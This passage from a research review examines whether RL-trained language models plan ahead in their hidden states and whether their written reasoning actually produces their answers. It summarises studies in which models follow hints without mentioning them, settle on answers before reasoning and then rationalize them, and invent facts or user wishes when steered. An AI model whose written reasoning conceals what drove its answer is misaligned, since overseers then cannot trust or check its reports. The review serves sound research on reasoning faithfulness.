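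This differs from lowering the sampling temperature, which does the same thing to one token at a time. Suppose one opening leads to a single response with a probability of 40 percent, and another leads to three responses with probabilities of 20 percent each. Squaring the probabilities of the openings (40 and 60 percent) favours the second, by 69 to 31. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses favours the first, by 57 to 43, because it leads to the most likely single response. Karan and Du describe this as an implicit bias towards planning for likely future tokens.

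Power sampling is also closely related to the RL objective. The formula for π* gives exactly this distribution if β is 1 and the reward is three times the logarithm of the base model's probability for the response. In effect, the method rewards responses for being likely instead of correct, so it can work only to the extent that likely solutions tend to be right.

Exact power sampling would require a sum over all possible responses, so Karan and Du approximate it. A program has the model write a block of 192 tokens, then picks a random earlier position and has the model rewrite everything from that point. The program keeps either the old or the new version, using a rule that favours the likelier one. It repeats the rewriting and selection ten times before moving on to the next block. For a typical response, this method uses about nine times as many tokens as ordinary generation, but it needs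 no training or answer key.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, programming | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, programming | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

On MATH-500, power sampling improved Qwen2.5-Math 87 percent as much as RL did, and a low temperature alone improved it two thirds as much. Much of RL's benefit for this model therefore came from making it choose likely tokens more consistently. The RL training used only mathematics problems, so the programming results are a less fair comparison. Phi-3.5-mini is an instruction-tuned model, and RL hardly improved its mathematics, so power sampling's advantage over RL there means little.

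In Karan and Du's method, the sampling program does the looking ahead. It extends a response, computes how likely the result is, and goes back to change an earlier part. The model can write the opening without its hidden states representing anything about the ending.

The result has not held up well on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues tested power sampling on three newer pairs of base and RL-trained models. On MATH-500, it recovered only 18 to 27 percent of the improvement from RL, measured from a baseline that already used a fairly low temperature. On AIME problems, it gave no consistent improvement. It also raised the share of responses that never reached an answer from 12 to 22 percent. This kind of sampler has difficulty with long responses and may need many more rewrites to approximate its target, so the failure may come from the approximation. Still, power sampling is currently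 a practical substitute for RL only on easier problems.

### Borrowing one token in 25

Zhang and colleagues also looked for where the RL-trained model's choices start to matter. They ran the base model and the RL-trained model side by side on the same text. Where both models had the same most likely next token, the researchers sampled from the base model as usual. Where the most likely tokens differed, at about 4 percent of positions, they used the RL-trained model's choice.

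| Method | Accuracy on 120 AIME problems |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, with "Alright" as its first word | 13.2% |
| The same, with the base model's own likeliest token wherever the models differ | 14.7% |
| Base model with the RL-trained model's token wherever they differ | 18.4% |
| RL-trained model | 19.3% |

The borrowed tokens recovered 90.5 percent of the improvement. The word "Alright" alone, which usually began the RL-trained model's responses, recovered 35 percent. The base model had probably seen this word at the start of careful solutions during pre-training, which would make it the clearest case of selection in the experiment. In successful responses to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, about three quarters of the other borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording, and less than 3 percent were strategic-sounding words like "Wait".

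The RL-trained model read the entire text before each choice, and every borrowed token affected what the base model wrote next, so the share of borrowed tokens, 4 percent, doesn't measure how much RL taught the model. The combined responses averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the base model's 3,248.

The combination also bears on the dispute over pass@k:

| Attempts (k) | Base model | RL-trained model | Combination |
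|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

In the first two columns, the base model catches up with the RL-trained model at 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues found. The combination solved more problems than the RL-trained model, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Using the RL-trained model for 92 percent of whole responses and the base model for the rest solved only 61.5 percent of problems. The RL-trained model's choices were therefore more useful than its score at 256 attempts suggests, and the loss of variety that came with them was at least partly avoidable.

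The base model could have written any of the borrowed words, but it lacked a reliable way to choose them at the right moment, which RL supplied. Zhang and colleagues changed only the text, not the hidden states, so the better choices could come from a representation of where the solution is going or from habits tied to what the model has just written.

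## How far ahead hidden states look during written reasoning

If an RL-trained model chooses its words well because it represents where its solution is going, its hidden states should contain information about text it has not written yet. Researchers can probe for this information before the response begins or at each step of its written reasoning. The model's planning horizon is how far ahead the probes succeed.

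### Predicting a response from its prompt

The broadest claim for a long horizon comes from Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*. They took the hidden states from which a model produces its first token and trained small neural networks to predict six properties of the response:

- its length in tokens
- the number of steps in a mathematical solution
- the animal the model would introduce into a story
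- the option it would choose after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct
- whether it would take the right side on a factual statement

The main comparison used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. The models always wrote their most likely token, so each prompt had only one response to predict.

The probes predicted all six properties better than chance. Predicted lengths and step counts correlated strongly with the actual ones for the tuned models, and less strongly for the base models. The probes worked on both base and tuned models for the other four properties. Dong and colleagues conclude that models learn to plan content during pre-training, but need further reinforcement through fine-tuning to plan length and structure.

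However, the base and tuned models had different tasks. The base models saw a few worked examples and had to mark the end of each response with a set phrase, while the tuned models received an ordinary request. The length of a base model's responses could be harder to predict because it stopped more erratically, not because it planned less. The comparison also reflects the effects of all post-training, not only RL.

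A prompt can also reveal a lot about the response. "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" calls for a longer answer than a question about a date, and a model is more likely to get a difficult medical question wrong than an easy one. A hidden state that contained only the topic and difficulty of the question would therefore let a probe predict the response's length and correctness. Dong and colleagues compared their probes with random guessing, but a stricter baseline would be a separate program that makes the same predictions from the text of the prompt alone.

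### Replacing the state that predicts the animal

Dong and colleagues leave open whether the hidden states they probed influence the response. Hanna and Ameisen tested this for the story task. They gave models the first sentences of 1,000 children's stories, asked for a next sentence that introduced a new animal, and kept the cases where that animal was one of the four most common. In Llama 3 8B, their probe scored between 0.6 and 0.7 out of 1 in almost every layer, similar to the original result.

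They then paired prompts that led to different animals and replaced one prompt's hidden states at the last token, in every layer, with the other's (activation patching). The model wrote the other prompt's animal in fewer than 10 percent of cases in every model they tested, and kept the original animal in more than 70 percent.

Hanna and Ameisen also note that the words before the animal did little to suggest which animal would follow. One model wrote "a small, curious fox", but many other animals could be small and curious. The story task therefore shows little sign of either forward or backward planning.

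The experiment shows that a probe can predict part of a response from a hidden state that has little effect on it. The replacement does not rule out every kind of early choice, because the model could still read the story's first sentence at the other positions and arrive at the same animal again.

### Following the probe through the reasoning

Most of those responses were short. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, researchers at Tencent probed hidden states throughout long written reasoning. Their probe passes one hidden state through a small trained network and then through the model's own output layer. They trained versions of it to predict the final answer, each of the next eight tokens, and the total length of the reasoning.

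The experiments used 12 tasks: three artificial problems that require many explicit steps, five tasks in mathematics or logic, and four that tested knowledge or reading. Every answer was a single token, such as the letter of an option, so that the probe could predict it.

The two models were Qwen3 32B and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. The researchers trained the second with RL on 48,000 problems of these kinds, rewarding only the right format and the right answer. After RL, it solved 98 percent of one kind of artificial problem, compared with 81 percent for Qwen3 32B, and its reasoning averaged about 1,300 characters per problem, compared with 10,600. The researchers treat this model as an "upper bound" on internal planning because it had been trained on the tasks and reasoned more stably.

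### An answer that appears with the last digit

That artificial problem was a version of parity. The prompt gives a string of 5 to 100 digits and asks whether a particular digit occurs an even or odd number of times. Qwen3 32B did no better than chance when it had to answer immediately. When the models reasoned in writing, they went through the string and kept a count. The table gives the probe's score for the final answer just after the model had counted each of the last three digits, where 50 percent is chance:

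| Model | Third-last digit | Second-last digit | Last digit | Highest score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-trained Qwen2.5 7B | 51% | 51% | 97% | 99% |
| Qwen3 32B | 52% | 51% | 94% | 97% |

The probe found no sign that either model looked even one digit ahead. Suppose the string is 7, 1, 7, 7 and the question is whether the number of 7s is odd or even. After the third digit, the count is 2. The last digit is already in the prompt, so one more lookup would give the answer, "odd". The probe could read the answer almost perfectly after the last digit, but one digit earlier it did no better than guessing.

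Results were similar on another artificial problem, in which the model had to decide whether a list of connections contained a path from one point to another. The answer could be read from the hidden states only after the model had written out a complete path or gone all the way round a loop.

These results are good evidence that RL doesn't teach a model to work out the whole solution internally before writing it down. They are weaker evidence that the model doesn't plan how to proceed. The RL-trained model could represent the plan "count the digits one by one, then report" from the start, and a probe for the answer would still score 50 percent. Parity is so hard to compute in one step that a model could hardly have computed the answer in advance anyway.

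### Rough early answers to easier questions

On questions of common sense and general knowledge, the probe often detected the answer within the first few tokens of reasoning. The researchers call this a "gist" rather than a plan. For Qwen3 32B, the probe's early predictions were less accurate on almost every task than the model's answers when made to answer without reasoning, and much less accurate than its answers after reasoning.

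The probe may have read the hidden state imperfectly, so this comparison does not show whether the model had an answer early on. Qwen3 32B answered 78 percent of the common-sense questions correctly without reasoning and 82 percent with it, so it could evidently work out most of these answers as soon as it had read the question.

When the probe was very confident within the first five tokens, the researchers skipped the rest of the reasoning and had the model answer directly. With this rule, Qwen3 32B skipped its reasoning on 16 percent of the common-sense questions and none of the parity problems, and its average accuracy over all 12 tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points. Whether the reasoning contributes to the answer when one is available this early is a separate question.

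### Coming tokens and the length of the reasoning

Probes that predict the next few tokens are a closer test of whether the model plans how to proceed. For each of the next two tokens in the RL-trained model, the probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time. Accuracy generally declined for later tokens, especially on knowledge questions. It declined less on parity and the path problem, where the reasoning repeats a fixed pattern.

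The probes were much less accurate on Qwen3 32B, particularly on those two tasks. This difference doesn't establish that RL on the tasks lengthened the horizon, because Qwen3 32B had also had RL on reasoning and the two models wrote different kinds of text. The smaller model wrote a short, uniform list, while Qwen3 32B wrote long passages with repeated checks. Uniform text is easier to predict from any hidden state, which also affected the probes on Llama 2-Chat.

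At the start of the reasoning, the probes predicted its total length poorly on most tasks. They did better on parity, where the reasoning grows with the length of the digit string in the prompt. They failed on the path problem, where the length of the reasoning depends on how far apart two points are, which the model can determine only by tracing the path. If the model had a full plan at the start, its hidden states would have encoded the length in both tasks. Success on parity alone is consistent with the model relying on a cue in the prompt.

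*On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a more positive result, mostly for Qwen models. A linear probe could predict the number of reasoning tokens from the question alone. The paper also found a direction in the hidden states that affected how long the model reasoned, which is causal evidence of a kind Dong and colleagues lacked. The choice of questions may explain part of the disagreement, because a probe can predict length from difficulty alone if the set includes both easy and hard problems.

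The direction may work by changing the probability of the token that ends the reasoning. If so, it would affect how soon the model stops. The model could adjust this based on the question's apparent difficulty, without representing any of the steps it will write.

### Training a model to hit a target length

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) compared the same model before and after RL more directly in *LARFT*. They trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on prompts that requested a certain number of words. The reward was 1 for an exact match and fell in proportion to the error, so a response of 240 words to a request for 300 earned 0.8. A second version combined this RL with practice at counting the words in the model's own responses.

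The researchers then tried to predict the length of each response from the hidden state at its first token. They used 100 prompts and tested each probe on prompts left out of its training. Predicted and actual lengths correlated most strongly for the version also trained to count. In all versions, length became predictable abruptly around the tenth of 28 layers. The researchers describe this as planning the length before writing.

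The requested length was in the prompt, however, and the trained models followed it more closely. On a wider test, the average error fell from 31 percent of the requested length to 17 percent with RL alone and 11 percent with the added counting practice. The probe would therefore improve even if training had not changed what the hidden state contained. For example, if the hidden state contains only the requested number, 300, it predicts the actual length loosely when a model writes anywhere from 200 to 400 words, but very well when the model always writes between 290 and 310.

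A fairer test would check whether the probe predicts the actual length better than the requested length does. For example, if the probe correctly predicted that a particular response would exceed the requested length, the hidden state would contain information beyond the instruction.

### Whether foresight grows as the model writes

A probe might fail early in a response because the model later changes its plan. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) argue in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* that this happens often. On their account, the model is uncertain at first because a person's prompt differs from text the model would write itself, so it starts with a generic plan. The plan shifts as the model's own text accumulates, then settles.

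Yan and colleagues asked instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to write 60 guesses at the heights of random British adults. Each model did this 69 times from different starting values. The hidden states predicted nearby numbers much better than distant ones. But at a fixed distance of three numbers ahead, the predictions improved as the list went on. Late in the list, the hidden states accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation in Llama's numbers and almost all of it in Qwen's.

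Repetition could produce the same improvement. The models always chose the most likely next token, which can lead to loops, and a looping list is as predictable as counting in twos. Asking for independent guesses does not guarantee a model will make them. Yan and colleagues also report how well their regressions fit the 69 lists, not how well they predict new ones. Each hidden state contains more than 3,500 numbers, so the regressions could be overfitting.

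In a second experiment, the models continued a list of 64 numbers drawn at random around a given average. When the average was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9, and its later numbers moved back towards 10. When it continued a list it had written itself, its first number averaged 9.4. Qwen showed the same pattern more weakly, averaging 8.5 after the random list and 10.2 after its own. This is reasonable evidence of a false first step, but it comes only from the models' outputs and does not show that a plan in the hidden states had changed.

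The parity results limit this explanation. By the second-to-last digit, a model may have written dozens of lines of counting, yet the probe still couldn't detect the answer. Writing more text evidently doesn't give a model the result of steps it hasn't yet taken.

### What the parity result can say about RL

A failed probe does not prove the information is absent. The Tencent researchers' probe reads one position and one layer at a time, so it could miss a plan spread over several positions. It could also miss an answer stored in a different form from the one the model uses at the end. Its success after the last digit shows only that it can read the answer in that final form.

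The RL-trained model is also a doubtful upper bound on how far ahead language models can look. Its reward depended on the final answer, and it could write out every step, so nothing in its training required it to look ahead internally. A model trained to answer without written reasoning might have had to. The model also had only 7 billion parameters, and Hanna and Ameisen found that preparation for a coming word increased with model size. Qwen3 32B gave a similar result on parity, which makes size a less likely explanation for the short horizon, but much larger models might still look further ahead.

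The results show that RL can raise accuracy on parity to 98 percent without the model holding the answer in advance. The main gap is that the researchers did not probe Qwen2.5 7B before they trained it, so the results can't show whether or how RL changed the horizon.

*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) studied instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters during RL training on tic-tac-toe. At the last token of the prompt, RL neither added nor removed information about the game's concepts, but it changed which features were most prominent in the middle layers. The study took no measurements after the prompt, so it would have missed any plan that formed during the reasoning.

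*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) examined Kimi K2.5, a model trained with RL to reason in writing. When the model had to write a row of dots instead of reasoning, the dots improved its answers, so it was doing some useful computation in its hidden states. The paper found no sign that RL had changed how the hidden states encode this computation.

RL may increase the breadth of a model's search more readily than its depth. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), RL led models with 20 and 50 million parameters to consider more alternative moves when they reasoned about puzzles in writing. Their maximum search depth stayed roughly the same, and they still struggled to find continuations of more than five moves.

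## Decisions made before the reasoning is written

On parity problems, a probe could read the answer only after the model had counted the last digit, but on common-sense questions it could often do so within the first few tokens. When the answer can be read that early, the model may already have chosen it, and the written reasoning may only justify the choice.

If a model's written steps produce its answer, changing the steps should change the answer. If the answer is settled before the steps are written, it should stay the same when the steps change, and altering that early decision should change both the answer and the argument for it. Researchers have tried all of these tests, with mixed results.

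### Choosing a tool

AI agents often have to decide whether to call a tool, such as a weather service. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) asked whether two small reasoning models, Qwen3 4B and GLM-Z1 9B, had decided this before they began to reason. They trained a probe to predict whether the model would call a tool from its hidden state just before the first reasoning token. They scored the probe by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random case with a tool call above a random one without, so guessing gives 0.5.

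On two sets of test questions, the AUC was above 0.9 for both models before any reasoning. It dipped about 5 percent of the way through the reasoning and was close to 1 by the end. The early prediction matched the final one more than 80 percent of the time.

The prompt lists the available tools, so it could account for much of this success, as it could for the probes that predicted a response's length from its prompt. The main experiments include no baseline that uses only the prompt.

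Steering gives more direct evidence. The researchers used the average difference between hidden states that preceded tool calls and those that did not, much as Maar and colleagues had done with rhymes. The table shows how often the strongest steering reversed the decision, with 100 examples in each cell:

| Model and test set | Steered away from a tool call | Steered towards a tool call |
|---|---|---|
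| Qwen3 4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3 4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1 9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1 9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 7 to 79 percent. Steering with similar strength along a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task did not reverse any decisions.

The written reasoning often changed to support the new decision. In one example, a user asked Qwen3 to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool was for setting the volume. The model normally wrote that it couldn't play music. When steered towards a tool call, it wrote that the right action was to set the volume to 100. Two other language models classified such changes. For Qwen3 on When2Call, they chose the same category for 58 of the decisions that steering had turned into tool calls. They classified 53 of these as cases where the model had invented facts, default values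 or user wishes.

However, the researchers steered the model while it read the prompt and at every token it wrote, so they changed more than its initial decision. Qwen3 was also harder to steer when it answered without reasoning. On When2Call, steering towards a tool call worked in 62 percent of cases with reasoning and 29 percent without. If the reasoning only justified a fixed choice, skipping it should not make the choice harder to change. Steering may have worked partly by making the model write arguments for a tool call, which it then followed. But a longer response also gives steering more tokens to act on, which could also explain the difference.

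### Steering yes-or-no answers

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, studied five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four tasks with two possible answers. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and they trained probes on the hidden state at the colon. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe's AUC before reasoning |
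|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behavior | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging claims about sports | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most. Its AUC there was only 0.69 to 0.78 for the other four models. Whether a model has an answer before it reasons seems to depend largely on whether it needs the reasoning to find one.

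Cox and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis in cases the model had answered correctly. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20 percent of the answers changed. When they inserted a mistake that implied the opposite answer, more than half of the answers about anachronisms changed in every model. On that task, the models could answer without their reasoning but still followed it when it was misleading, so an early choice is not necessarily final.

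To test whether the early state affected the answer, the researchers added the probe's direction to the hidden states as the model wrote. This changed answers more often than random vectors of the same length did, especially in the larger models. Some steered responses contained a made-up premise, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. Others contained correct facts but ended with a conclusion that did not follow from them.

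Cox and colleagues argue that in the second kind of response, the answer cannot have come from the reasoning. But they also steered the tokens of the answer, and they acknowledge that this may simply have favoured one final word over the other. Steering the reasoning but not the answer would separate these explanations. In a further test on a reasoning model, they had some success predicting the answer but little success changing it.

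### A plan that makes the text less informative

An early state that represents a later tool call and helps cause it would count as forward planning. It would also count as backward planning if it shaped the argument leading to the call. The argument for setting the volume would then resemble "like a starving", which Claude wrote partly because it led to "rabbit".

Written reasoning is supposed to help determine the answer, whereas a line of verse doesn't need to establish that "rabbit" is the correct ending. If the model chooses an answer first and then writes whatever leads to it, the reader may learn very little from even a well-planned argument about why the model chose that answer. The same experiment can therefore support the claim that the model has a hidden plan while casting doubt on whether its text is reasoning.

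A model that commits to an answer early may still reason. It may have worked out the answer in its hidden states while reading the question, and it may use the written steps to check that answer. An early preference may also be too weak to count as a commitment.

### Following a hint without mentioning it

A model might also settle on an answer because the prompt suggests one. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a statement that an expert favours option A. They called a response "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted option, "aligned" if it would have chosen that option anyway, and "resistant" if it kept its own answer. They left out responses that mentioned the hint.

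Before the model wrote any reasoning, a probe could distinguish motivated responses from the other two kinds with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82. It distinguished motivated from aligned responses about as well as GPT-5 nano, which could read the complete reasoning.

This is only moderate accuracy, and the probe may not be detecting a decision. A model is probably more likely to follow a hint when it is unsure of the answer, so a probe could help predict a switch even if the hidden state represented only the model's uncertainty. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open whether the features their probes use cause the model to follow the hint.

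They also tested whether probes could identify the hint at different points in the reasoning. In one experiment with Qwen3 8B, a probe identified the hinted option with 99 percent accuracy at the start. Accuracy fell almost to chance in the middle and rose to 95 percent near the end. At the end of the reasoning, probes could identify the hint even when the model had not followed it, so they were detecting more than the model's upcoming answer.

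A model can favour a wrong answer without any hint. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3 8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away in order to wash a car. Under each of five sets of instructions, 85 to 100 percent of sampled responses recommended walking, and reasoning at length rarely corrected this. Jo then used a second model, trained to answer questions about hidden states, to read the first model's hidden states just before the recommendation. The second model's output was "walk" for 15 of 22 responses, compared with 4 of 23 clear readings on unrelated text.

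The 15 responses included five of the six that eventually recommended driving. Walking may have been the model's default answer, which its reasoning occasionally overrode at the last moment. In the wider experiment, nine of the ten correct recommendations came after written reasoning. But the samples are small, and these readings came after most of the reasoning, so they do not show that the model had decided before it began reasoning.

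### The option a model is about to name

A model's written reasoning often includes several options before the final answer. Just before the model names an option, its hidden state must contain the information needed to write that name. A probe that seems to detect the final answer may therefore be detecting the option the model is about to name.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated the two by training different probes on the same hidden states. They used an artificial task with several candidate answers and examined the token before the model first named a wrong candidate, provided it had not yet named the right one. They included only responses that ended with the correct answer:

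| Model | Next candidate mentioned | Chance | Final answer | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 96.6% | 23.4% | 22.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.7% | 24.4% | 24.0% | 19.2% |

The final answer became readable only when the model was about to write it. In Qwen3.5 4B, accuracy was 18 percent sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, 39 percent four tokens before it, and 86 percent one token before it.

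Han and colleagues then replaced the model's hidden state before one candidate with its hidden state before another. In 70 percent of cases, the model named the second candidate instead, but its final answer hardly ever changed. This experiment was exploratory, but it suggests that a hidden state can control which candidate the model names next without controlling its final answer.

They found the opposite pattern when Qwen3 8B reasoned about questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, while the probe for the next option beat its own by 23. The final-answer probe was already 40 points above its baseline before the model had named any option. This probe evidently tracked the answer the model would give rather than the correct one, since on questions the model got wrong, it predicted the model's answer 80 percent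 of the time and the correct answer only 12 percent.

Han and colleagues cannot tell what reversed the result, because they changed the model, task, probe and positions together. A comparison designed to separate these influences failed because the next-option probes did not train reliably on the artificial task. Their main steering experiment was also uninformative, since steering changed none of 400 answers in a test where it should have changed them.

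The difference between the tasks is a plausible explanation. Without reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B did no better than chance on the artificial problems, whereas a model can often answer an exam question from memory. This explanation would fit the results for logical deduction and anachronisms.

### Decisions that form during the reasoning

Stopping a model partway through its reasoning shows whether it can already give the answer. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, did this with two models on 200 GSM8K problems:

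| Reasoning written before the model had to answer | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| One step | 2% | 2% |
| Two steps | 14% | 8% |
| Three steps | 27% | 14% |
| Complete reasoning | 56% | 49% |

Of the problems each model eventually answered correctly, it got only about 4 percent right when forced to answer after one step. A forced answer shows only what the model can write at that point, and its hidden states could contain information it cannot yet use. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the models usually chose the answer first and then justified it.

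*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) found a decision that formed late in the model's reasoning. Qwen3 8B read part of a group conversation and decided whether to join in or stay silent. Before the model reasoned, a probe predicted its decision with an AUC of 0.664, while a simple program that read only the conversation scored 0.631. The probe's AUC was about the same three quarters of the way through the reasoning, then rose to 0.976 at the end.

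They also fine-tuned a version of the model to decide without reasoning. A probe could read this version's decision straight from the prompt, with an AUC of 0.997, so the method can detect an early decision when there is one.

The high score at the end is less informative, because by then the model may have written its decision in words. The early result also changed when complete conversations replaced short reconstructed ones, with the hidden states then holding a modest early signal beyond what the text revealed. Even so, the same comparison with a text-only program would have made the tool-calling results easier to interpret.

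### Changing the steps to see whether they matter

A common test of written reasoning is to put errors into some of the steps and measure how much accuracy falls. Garcia gave Qwen2.5 3B complete solutions to GSM8K problems, with errors introduced into different parts. Errors in the last third reduced accuracy by 76 percentage points, while errors elsewhere made almost no difference. This does not necessarily mean that the last steps contributed most to working out the answer.

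But the last third also contained the sentence that stated the answer. When Garcia replaced this sentence with neutral wording and repeated the test, errors in the last third reduced accuracy by only 4 points. A further experiment varied the reasoning and the stated answer separately:

| Solution given to Qwen2.5 3B | Correct stated answer | Wrong stated answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 100% | 40% |
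| Wrong reasoning | 95% | 2% |

The model mostly copied the stated answer. In a similar test, the reasoning was correct except for a wrong final line. Qwen2.5 7B followed that line every time, while Qwen2.5 32B did so 1 percent of the time. A model may use a finished solution differently from reasoning it is writing itself. Copying a stated answer could also affect the test by Cox and colleagues, because reasoning altered to imply the opposite answer may state that answer outright.

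Mendi and Bent found that cutting Qwen3 8B's reasoning short changed many of its decisions, but replacing the missing text with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Without normal reasoning, the model tended to speak at almost every opportunity. Disrupting the format was therefore enough to alter its behavior, so the changes caused by truncation don't by themselves show that the model needed the missing text. When Mendi and Bent compared truncated reasoning with filler, they found that the content of the reasoning had a modest but reliable influence.

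### Do models trained with RL report what influenced them?

Most of these experiments examine finished models, so they can't show what RL changed. Several used the smaller Qwen3 models, which were not themselves trained with RL.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) studied models that had been trained with RL. They put hints into questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. According to Jo, the models did so only 25 to 39 percent of the time. Cox and colleagues cite the same work for a figure below 20 percent, perhaps because the two figures refer to different models or types of hint.

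Chen and colleagues also tracked this rate during RL that rewarded only the outcome. *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, an online essay, reports that the rate rose slightly and then quickly levelled off. A higher rate would mean that the reasoning disclosed more of what had influenced the model, but it would not show that the written steps produced the answer, since a model could choose the hinted option first and mention the hint afterwards.

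### Tokens that no longer help

The essay offers an explanation for the levelling off. Suppose a model assesses loan applications and is rewarded for following a hidden rule to approve Canadian applicants and reject American ones. At first, responses that discuss nationality lead to the rewarded decision more often than others, so RL makes such discussion more common. Meanwhile, the model may learn to apply the rule in its hidden states when it writes the decision. Once it can do this reliably, mentioning nationality earns no extra reward, so RL stops encouraging it.

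Similarly, other text can remain because RL also reinforces text that merely accompanied a good decision. If the model later learns to decide without that text, rewarding only the decision does not train it to stop writing the text. The essay compares these leftover passages to vestigial organs, which persist after losing their original function.

Andy Arditi, who had worked on the loan experiment, tested the idea by making a trained model give its recommendation without reasoning. Its accuracy fell from 99.5 percent to 73.6 percent under the original instructions, and to 81.3 percent under instructions that asked only for a recommendation. The essay concludes that the model mostly did not need its reasoning and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format.

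That conclusion is too generous, because if guessing would be right half the time, the model lost between 37 and 52 percent of its advantage over guessing. Some of the loss may well come from the format, as in Mendi and Bent's experiment, but this test can't separate the effect of the format from a loss of useful reasoning.

The proposal also depends on how developers train the model. A commenter objected that a penalty for long responses would probably remove most of the useless tokens, and the essay's author agreed.

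### Reasoning before and after RL

The most direct comparison comes from Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 3B with RL on 40 types of puzzle, rewarding correct answers. Before and after training, they cut the model's reasoning off after each token and measured how this affected its answer:

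causal importance = average over k of JS(pₖ, p_T)

Here pₖ is the probability the model gives to its final answer after the first k tokens of reasoning, and p_T is the probability after all of them. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. A score near zero means the model was about equally likely to give its final answer wherever its reasoning stopped.

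Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 tasks it ended below 0.1. It rose reliably only where RL improved accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. On geometry problems, for example, the trained model wrote out concrete intermediate calculations and relied on them more. But on a matrix rearrangement task, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to vague plans.

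A model can get a low score even if it had not decided on its answer before it began. Suppose its confidence in the final answer jumps from 25 to 95 percent partway through its reasoning. With natural logarithms, the score is about 0.26 if the jump comes nine tenths of the way through, but only 0.03 if it comes one tenth of the way through. The text before the jump could be equally necessary in both cases. A model that solves a problem quickly and then checks its work would therefore score poorly.

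A second experiment makes this explanation less likely. Yu and colleagues also trained the model with RL to answer directly, without reasoning. On the tasks where the reasoning had ended up with low scores, this version did about as well as the one that wrote reasoning, or better. On those tasks, RL could teach the model to find the answer in its hidden states, and writing out the reasoning helped little. This supports the idea of useless tokens better than the loan experiment does, because the model had practised answering without reasoning.

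Other before-and-after studies found that reasoning can get worse as accuracy improves. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports that RL often made reasoning less faithful in models that process images. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) found that rewarding only outcomes led small reasoning models to write unfaithful steps more often on the way to correct answers. Both studies relied at least partly on another language model's judgment of the text, so they are better evidence of whether the steps looked sound than of whether the trained model used them.

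Mendi and Bent tested whether RL changed when the model's decision formed. After RL, as before, the decision became readable only during the reasoning. But this RL barely improved the model's decisions. In about 15 of every 16 groups of responses, all the responses earned the same reward, which gave the algorithm nothing to learn from. Increasing the variety of the responses fixed most of that problem but didn't improve the results. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about RL that succeeds in teaching a new skill.

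They also tried giving the model a bonus when its decision was correct but changed if the reasoning was cut short. The bonus did not make the model depend more on the content of the reasoning. One likely reason is that a model could earn the bonus by relying on the presence of some text in that position, whatever the text was.

Yu and colleagues had more success when they first trained the model to imitate a small set of good solutions. Causal importance was then higher before RL and rose further during it. They also tried adding causal importance to the reward, together with a measure of whether another model could work out the answer from the reasoning alone. Both measures improved, and the model was as accurate as with ordinary RL. Since the model could reach the same accuracy whether or not it relied on its written steps, rewarding correct answers did not determine whether it would rely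 on them.

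## When a system may be said to plan or to reason

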